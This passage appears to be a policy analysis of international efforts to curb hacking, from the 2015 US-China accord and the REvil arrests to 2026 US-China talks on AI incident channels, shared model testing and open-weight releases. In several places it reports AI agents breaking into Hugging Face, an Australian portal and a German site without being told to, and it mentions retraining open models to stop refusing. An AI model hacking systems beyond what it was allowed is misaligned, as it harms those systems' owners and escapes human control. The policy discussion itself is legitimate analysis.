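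The accord spread quickly. Britain made a similar deal with China within a month, and in November 2015 the G20, a group of the largest economies, adopted nearly the same words. Burke argues that the G20 would probably not have done so without the US-China deal, since by some estimates China accounted for over half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage. These later commitments weakened along with the original one. Burke adds that the Trump administration made matters worse by treating economic security as part of national security, which blurred the distinction the accord depended on.

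### Russia and the REvil arrests

The Colonial Pipeline attack led to a more direct test of whether rivals can act together against criminals. At a summit in Geneva in June 2021, President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack, and the two agreed that experts would discuss ransomware. Russia made no detailed public promise. After the Kaseya attack about two weeks later, Biden phoned Putin and told him the United States expected him to act against gangs on Russian soil even when the state hadn't sponsored them.

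American officials passed on information about individual hackers and waited to see whether anyone was arrested. They could also watch for changes in the attacks. In September the FBI's deputy director said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown.

On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that, at the request of the United States, it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 members of the ransomware group REvil and seized more than 426 million roubles and 20 luxury cars. An American official said that one of those detained was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The case remains the clearest public example of Russia arresting ransomware hackers at American request.

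By then REvil was of little use to anyone. According to news reports, the United States and its partners had hacked the gang's servers and forced it offline the previous October. Russia was also massing troops on Ukraine's border, and some observers saw the arrests as a sign of what Moscow could offer if the West made concessions. Russia invaded on 24 February. In April a Russian security official said that Washington had closed the channel.

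Russian courts eventually convicted eight of the men, but on charges involving stolen payment cards and malware, not the attacks on JBS or Kaseya. Four were sentenced in October 2024 to between four and a half and six years. The other four were sentenced to five years in June 2025 and released because they had already spent most of that time in custody. Other gangs kept operating from Russia throughout.

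The REvil case offers evidence for and against cooperation. Russia could plainly find the gang's members when it wanted to, so sheltering hackers is a choice rather than a sign of weak policing. But it made the arrests during a crisis, when the gang was already broken, and it stopped cooperating as soon as its broader relationship with the United States collapsed.

### Rules for every country

In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour online. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and should respond to reasonable requests to stop attacks on critical infrastructure. States should also try to prevent the spread of malicious hacking tools, which is close to what a restriction on AI models would do. The General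 Assembly then called on all UN members to follow the norms.

The norms have no inspectors or penalties, and DarkSide, REvil and i-Soon all flourished after states agreed to them in 2015. A government can avoid the rule about territory by saying it didn't know about the hacking, and the experts reasonably accepted in a later report that no state could monitor everything on its networks. A victim can weaken this defence by sending the host government names and addresses, as Biden's officials did. The norms then give the victim an agreed standard to cite, though they can't force the host to act.

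The UN Convention against Cybercrime looks stronger because it is a binding treaty. Russia proposed it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Countries that join must criminalize hacking, online fraud and several other acts, preserve electronic evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night to help foreign police. China, Russia, Britain and the European Union were among those that signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, while the United States did not. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it.

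Human rights groups and technology companies had campaigned against the treaty. It requires countries to help each other collect evidence on any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes critics with long prison terms could therefore ask other countries for those critics' data. Security researchers add that the treaty doesn't oblige countries to exempt people who break into systems in good faith to report flaws. Its defenders reply that a country may refuse a request if it suspects that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. That safeguard works for a request from Moscow to London, but offers little protection when both governments jail the same kinds of people.

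The convention would also do little about safe havens. A country that refuses to extradite its own citizens has to consider prosecuting them itself, and the REvil trials show how such a prosecution can turn out. An older treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, has about 80 members, but Russia and China never joined. Russia objected to a clause that lets police obtain some data stored abroad without the host government's consent.

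### Keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists

Rivals have cooperated more successfully against nuclear terrorism. Gallagher (2019) writes in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that the United States and China have mixed motives towards each other, but that both can gain by keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. She also writes that they have more interests in common than the United States and the Soviet Union had.

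The main agreement is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, weeks after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. It requires every country to refuse help to any non-state actor that seeks nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make such efforts a crime, and to guard the relevant materials and control their export. It binds even countries that never signed a treaty on these weapons. To win China's support, the sponsors dropped a reference to intercepting shipments.

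A committee collects reports from governments on the laws they have passed. It has no inspectors and has never punished a country for falling short. All but a handful of UN members have reported at least once, and many have adopted new laws, although poorer countries often lack the staff to enforce them. The absence of nuclear terrorism since 2004 isn't evidence that the resolution worked, because no terrorist group had used a nuclear weapon before then either. The resolution more clearly succeeded in getting the United States, Russia and China to accept a duty to police companies and individuals within their own borders. They could accept it easily because none of them stood to gain from terrorists having nuclear weapons.

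Governments have also helped rivals guard their weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, so a thief or a rebellious officer can't use it. During the Cold War the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, because a Soviet weapon that was stolen or used without authorisation would have endangered Americans too. It did not do the same for China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that circumstances favoured sharing with both countries, but American experts lacked the history of working with Chinese and Pakistani experts that they had with Soviet ones.

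American and Chinese weapons laboratories built up contacts in the 1990s, but these ended amid accusations that China had stolen American weapons designs. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for much of that period, argues in a 2026 history from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies that the usual American account exaggerates the theft and overlooks how cooperation helped China become a responsible nuclear state. His job gave him both close knowledge of the subject and a reason to defend the contacts.

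American officials also feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. RAND sees a similar risk in sharing AI safety methods with China, since a test that measures how well a model hacks could also help somebody train a model to hack better. It suggests starting with safer subjects, such as how to report incidents. Methods for protecting model weights from theft would be the closest equivalent to the locks, because each country would benefit if the other's weights stayed out of criminals' hands. But those methods could also help a spy, whereas knowing how a lock worked was of little use to anyone who couldn't reach the weapon.

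### Treating hacking tools as goods

Some governments have tried to control hacking tools instead of the hackers. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on a list of weapons and sensitive goods that need an export licence. In December 2013 they added to the list systems for creating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. Britain and France had pushed for the change after activists found that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments in the Middle East. Each member writes its own rules and decides its own licences, and the others can't overrule it.

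The word "technology" caused the trouble, because someone who finds a flaw and explains to the software's maker how to exploit it is passing on technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department published draft rules in May 2015, researchers pointed out that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company, or even to discuss one with a colleague abroad. Google said it might have to apply for thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments, nearly all hostile. HP withdrew its support from a hacking contest in Japan because the legal position was too complicated.

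The department dropped the draft and reopened talks with its partners. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States brought in its own rules in 2022, with a broad exception for most security work. Researchers had won, but more than eight years after the group's first decision. The original controls had restricted defenders as well as attackers, as AI companies' filters now do.

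The controls had some effect in Europe. German prosecutors investigated the spyware maker FinFisher over unlicensed exports to Turkey, and the company became insolvent in 2022. But other sellers worked from countries outside the group, including Israel. The controls also depend on how strictly officials grant licences. Israel applies similar controls, but it licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to many governments.

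Britain and France tried a wider approach in February 2024 with the Pall Mall Process, which brings together governments, technology companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss the market in commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments backed a code of practice. They promised to oversee their own use of these tools, to consider sellers' records before buying, and to use export controls and other penalties against irresponsible companies. The code is voluntary and has no outside inspectors. Russia and China have not joined, and Israel was missing from the original declaration.

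It is too early to say whether the code has changed much. The Coruna iPhone exploits still reached ordinary thieves in 2025, the year governments adopted the code. The code may be most useful because it applies to buyers. Governments are the industry's main customers, and a seller that loses several of them has a strong reason to be careful, wherever it is based.

### Which agreements held

The results of the agreements seem to have depended more on what governments were asked to give up than on whether the agreements were legally binding.

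| Agreement | What it cost a government to comply | Could outsiders see a breach? | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama-Xi accord | Some stolen secrets, though Xi wanted tighter control anyway | Partly, through security firms | Threatened sanctions | Fewer detected break-ins for two or three years |
| US-Russian ransomware contacts | Little, once REvil had collapsed | Yes | Unspecified threats | One round of arrests |
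| UN norms | Useful proxies | Seldom, because a state can plead ignorance | None | Havens continued |
| Resolution 1540 | Very little | Partly, through published laws | None used | Widespread new laws |
| Wassenaar rules | Some sales | Seldom, because licences are confidential | Left to each member | Narrower rules, a few investigations |

Earlier agreements worked best when the promises were modest and served a leader's other aims. Xi had his own reasons to rein in hackers who took private work, and no great power wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons. Governments that valued the people they were supposed to stop, as Russia valued its hacking gangs, took only token action.

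Pressure also seems to have helped, but it works only on states with something to lose. The threat of sanctions mattered to Beijing because Chinese companies sold goods to Americans. It matters much less to North Korea, and it lost force with Russia after 2022, when the West imposed most of the sanctions it had available. Nobody can say how much each of these conditions contributed, because there are so few cases and several of the conditions were usually present together.

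A promise can last for a time without good verification. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, before they had agreed on how to verify compliance, and the pause lasted nearly three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the strain on the pause to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and rivalry. The 2015 accord between the United States and China lasted about as long before American officials openly accused China of breaking it. Two or three years would be too short to end an arms race, but it is several times longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

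States can also lose a shared interest when one of them starts to need a third country's help. For 15 years a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on breaches of its sanctions against North Korea, including cryptocurrency thefts by North Korean hackers. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, while it was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine.

In 2016, Segal thought the United States and China shared an interest in keeping hacking abilities from non-state actors but would struggle to cooperate on it, because they distrusted each other and disagreed about so much else. He was answering Dave Aitel, a former NSA official, who expected skilled states to cooperate more easily because "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". Aitel's argument is more relevant now that AI gives the strongest states better tools, because they need less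 help from criminals. But Russia mostly gets disruption and deniability from its gangs, and better tools don't replace those.

An agreement limited to terrorists would be the easiest for rival governments to sign, but the least useful against AI-assisted hacking, because terrorists have done so little of it. Criminal gangs have done much more, and some governments protect them. Limiting which models companies may publish would avoid part of this problem, because governments could do so without first agreeing on which hackers are criminals.

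## The talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two governments would work together to keep the strongest models from non-state actors. By early December neither had published any such arrangement, and their public statements mostly concerned other dangers, such as AI agents that escape human control and the use of AI in war.

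### From Geneva to Busan

Officials from the two countries held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. Zheng Lefeng, in his reply to Chan, writes that the two sides differed in how they saw the threat and how they made policy, and that the change of government in Washington then prevented any substantive result.

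Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is more critical. According to Axios, she told reporters that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats with no technical knowledge of AI. These two complaints are only partly consistent, because diplomats without technical training would struggle to collect technical secrets, though they could learn which restrictions Washington was planning.

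Americans want to gather information too. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that talking lets Washington see where China is succeeding and failing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes her asking whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". If both sides come partly to study each other, they have a reason to keep meeting even when they agree on nothing, but also a reason to say little about how they protect or test their own models.

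The presidents made more progress on an easier subject in Lima in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither had announced any plan to hand those decisions to a machine, so the promise required little of them, and Zheng calls it largely symbolic. He still sees it as a precedent for agreeing on limits despite their rivalry. Donald Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025.

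### The protocol announced in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. American officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use such a model to disrupt the financial system. Treasury officials had signalled before the trip that the presidents would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*

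On the first day of the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Neither government published anything afterwards that went as far. The White House's summary of 17 May dealt mainly with economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that the presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

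In the same interview, Bessent said he did not think there would be any discussions if China were leading in AI. He said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then "roll those out to the world", TechCentral reported. In July, by contrast, Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026).

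Each public thus heard that the other side had entered the talks out of weakness. Beijing would find it awkward to adopt rules that Bessent has advertised as American. If he is right that China is interested only while it is behind, its interest will fade as its companies catch up. By then, Chinese open-weight models would also be more useful to criminals.

### The September proposals

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American officials prepared more specific ideas. They wanted the two countries to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks together, and suggested asking AI laboratories in both to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. They also wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models and the prospect of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI, sounded out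 the Chinese side. These details come from anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. A Treasury spokesperson denied that any meeting was planned.

"AI-directed" attacks can mean attacks by criminals who use AI or by AI agents that nobody told to attack, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. The second meaning was becoming more prominent. China's cyberspace regulator had just warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks". A blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on the strongest models should apply equally to both countries.

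On 20 September Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

After the summit, the two governments published almost the same commitments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to continue in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both as well, but used the term "super intelligence" throughout and said the presidents had agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish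 AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list still calls the technology AI and records no such agreement.

China's separate account of the presidents' conversation differed in substance. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That is the closest Beijing has come in these talks to the aim Bessent announced in May, although "misuse" could equally cover use by American spies or soldiers.

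Trump was less open to transparency than his treasury secretary. Within a week of Bessent's call for it, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more, while his government's estimates were four to eight months, depending on the model and the test. If he is overestimating the lead, he will also underestimate how soon he may need Beijing's help in keeping strong models off the internet.

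### Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next meeting to produce an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The differences were clear the following week. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, signed by the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American-led group. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, VOA (2026) reported. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese firms from renting American hardware in other countries'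 data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific countries. The table compares Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese government's account, with what Trump and Bessent told journalists the next day.

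| Subject | American officials | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | "Joint guardrails", without details | More communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI |
| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions, and AI must not act alone in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of armed forces |
| Criminals and terrorists | No joint measure | Praise for joint work against drugs and online fraud, without connecting it to AI |

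The military promise appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It may still be real, since a promise to keep a person in command of each army suits both governments and neither could easily check whether the other kept it. Trump's "joint guardrails" are vaguer. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would look like, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same week he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" and the Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

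Bessent also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The evidence doesn't support the first claim, since ransomware gangs have paid for American models too. Blaming China for a shared danger also weakens the case for a joint rule.

### The channel in December, and Miami

The incident channel was not working in mid-November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Officials were relying on direct contact between senior people, according to VOA. Neither side mentioned the channel opening in its account of the meeting, and as of early December nobody had publicly reported that it had opened.

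Even a working line of communication between the two governments would carry little information, because neither reliably learns about incidents from its own companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The White House's September agreement with six technology companies doesn't require them to notify a regulator either. China's government has far more power over its companies, but that power is divided among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best Chinese experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models.

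Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit near Miami. Neither government has published an agenda for AI there. The guardrails and the channel are still unfinished, but trade is more urgent because the two countries' tariff truce ends on 10 January 2027. They also have not set a date for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, says Xi's team must "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls.

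Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and analysts in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, expect this to limit what Trump can deliver. Some Democrats want tighter chip controls, and Beijing would probably respond to those by cooperating less on other subjects.

### Common guidelines for models

Chan proposes that the two countries agree on nonbinding guidelines for releasing strong models. The guidelines would limit how much models help with hacking and with chemical and biological weapons, and define which uses count as high-risk. The governments would exchange lists of things a model should refuse to do. These lists reveal little to a rival if they leave out how each company's filters work.

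Outsiders could check much of this by using the models. Suppose a company promises that its service refuses 99% of harmful requests. If a tester sends 300, about three will get through if the promise is true, and about 15 if the real rate is 95%. A few hundred requests would expose a large shortfall, but not a weakness that takes an expert days to find. Chinese testers would also need permission to use American services that are closed to customers in China.

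Open weights are the main difficulty for the guidelines. The published version of GLM-5.3 would probably have satisfied a guideline about refusals, but anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. The guidelines would therefore have to cover which weights companies may publish. They would also not apply to developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, unless those countries joined.

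China may be considering limits of its own. According to Delo, the government has sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, though this is one commentary's account and no rule has been published. Such restrictions would fit the approach of Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese essayists, who recommends that both countries adopt similar safety practices in parallel without first negotiating a large agreement. China could delay publishing the weights of its strongest models while the United States extended its voluntary reviews to open models, as American officials considered doing in August. Each country could check whether the other was complying because open models are released publicly.

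The American idea that laboratories should police themselves is less promising. The companies are commercial rivals, and Anthropic, which has accused Moonshot of copying its models, would hesitate to tell Moonshot which tricks defeat its filters. In China, a company's reports about its customers might also reach the state. Binding rules look unlikely for now, since shortly before the September summit both governments signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 text that discourages AI-specific rules.

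### Information about malicious users

Chan has described two versions of information sharing. In the Brookings essay, the governments would exchange examples of harmful requests, patterns of behaviour and, where possible, the identities of the individuals or groups involved. In his interview with Hass, he mentions only "categories of threat actors". Sharing only categories avoids most of the risk that a government would expose its own spies or teach the other side's spies how to avoid detection. It is also much less useful, because companies and police need more than a category to identify whom to ban or arrest. Anthropic already publishes many patterns of attackers' behaviour, along with some of their internet addresses, so exchanging these privately would mainly save time.

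Sharing suspects' identities could do more against gangs that use several companies' models, since no one company sees the whole operation. The companies could compare account details in scrambled form, so that each learned only which suspects it had in common with the others. But a government could slip the email addresses of dissidents or journalists into the list of suspects and learn which of them use American models. Those people would have no way to object to the exchange.

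Neither side could verify that the other was sending everything it knew. Each could only check whether its own tips led to closed accounts or police action. The two countries already work this way on drugs. China's foreign ministry says recent joint investigations solved several cases and led to dozens of arrests across the two countries. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had also brought results. AI-assisted fraud would be a more practical starting point than intrusions, because fraud networks have fewer ties to either country's intelligence services and the police have contacts in the other country.

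### The hotline

The incident channel is the only one of these proposals that both governments have formally accepted, but they have not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. A broad definition would overwhelm the operators with reports of ordinary crime, while a narrow one would leave out most of what criminals do with AI.

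A government that calls its rival to report an intrusion reveals that one of its systems was weak and that it noticed the break-in. Calling to admit that it lost control of an AI agent would reveal what an unreleased model can do.

The larger problem is whether to believe the answer. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing was behind an attack on a power company. Beijing would deny it whether or not it was guilty, so a denial alone leaves the probability at 50%. Now suppose Beijing sends server logs pointing to a criminal group, and that there is a 60% chance it could send such logs if innocent but only a 10% chance it could fake them if guilty. Receiving the logs raises the probability that Beijing is innocent to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the line needs technicians who have agreed beforehand on what evidence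 to send, as well as diplomats.

A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Regular test calls would show whether the line works, but not whether a government would use it honestly when its own hackers were involved.

A channel between the United States and China leaves out other countries. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government data portal and a German website, and neither Australia nor Germany would hear about a similar incident through this channel. A company is likely to be the first to know about an incident, but the United States and China have not announced any role for companies.

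### Shared tests

Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could give the two governments a common way to judge when a model is too dangerous to publish. Each would have to describe how it measures hacking ability, what tools it gives the model and which score it would consider dangerous. Those details could also help the other side train a model that is better at hacking, the risk that RAND raised. The exchange would not include the main American test, because Trump's June order made it classified.

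The two countries could start by testing Kimi K3, a model they both already have. Ten runs by American and British testers put its true success rate on The Last Ones somewhere between under 1% and about 45%. If Chinese testers ran it 50 times on an identical network and it succeeded five times, the range would narrow to roughly 3% to 22%. Those 50 runs would cost $2,300 if each cost $46, as AISI's long run with GLM-5.2 did. Because the model's weights are published, each country could repeat the other's tests, so neither would have to trust the other's figures or open its own laboratories.

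This would not show what a country's secret models can do, and it would leave out developers elsewhere. It might also leave out the strongest testing institute, since Britain's AISI has a yearly budget of nearly $90 million, according to Delo, while America's CAISI has about $15 million. Hart advises judging the talks by who comes for China, since sending technical experts would suggest that Beijing was serious. The same test applies to an American delegation led by the Treasury.

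### Wider agreements through the United Nations

Zheng thinks a deal between two countries can't contain a technology that spreads this easily. He wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a few limits and then take them to the UN, which already has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Both could add criminals and terrorists to their agendas and spell out each state's duty to prevent misuse. Governments would mostly exchange reports on their laws, as they do on keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. Such reports reveal few secrets but prove little about what a government does in practice.

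Poorer countries would gain a say. Qi points out that they have fewer regulators and police to deal with AI-assisted crime, and suggests following the example of public health, where networks of governments, laboratories and companies give early warning of outbreaks. A similar network could alert a hospital in a small country to a new attack tool, even if the country has no direct contact with Washington or Beijing.

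The United States is the country most likely to stay out of a UN rule. Trump objects to "globalist regulation", and Hass and Chan say that Xi wants to present China as a leader in governing AI, which gives Washington another reason to stay away. American officials are instead building their own group, Pax Silica, whose members have promised to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, power supplies and computer networks. But the group excludes China, whose companies publish most of the strong open-weight models, so it can do little about the easiest way for criminals to get such a model.

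Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports the practical steps but doubts they will be enough while the great powers prepare to use the same technology against each other. Chan told AFP before Shenzhen that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What is left of the May aim

Keeping strong models from criminals and terrorists remains one of several topics in the talks. According to VOA, people briefed on the preparations for Shenzhen told Reuters that the two sides planned to discuss managing the misuse of AI. Neither side's public account of the meeting mentions a joint measure against non-state actors, and nobody has published the protocol that Bessent announced.

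Runaway agents are an easier subject for the two governments because neither wants them, and neither would be accusing the other by proposing a rule against them. A serious discussion of criminals would soon turn to China's open-weight models, American companies' failures to keep gangs off their services, and hackers whom governments employ or tolerate. The broader agenda could still help indirectly against criminals and terrorists. Testing before release can uncover a model's hacking ability whether the eventual attacker is a person or the model itself, and the governments could use a channel built for accidents to warn each other about a terrorist plot.

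The talks now mostly leave out ordinary crime. The American proposal in September covered incidents that could affect national security, which would rarely include a gang using a downloaded model to extort money from a dental clinic. The talks are most likely to help such victims through the older police cooperation on fraud, or through a decision by Beijing to delay publishing the next strong model.
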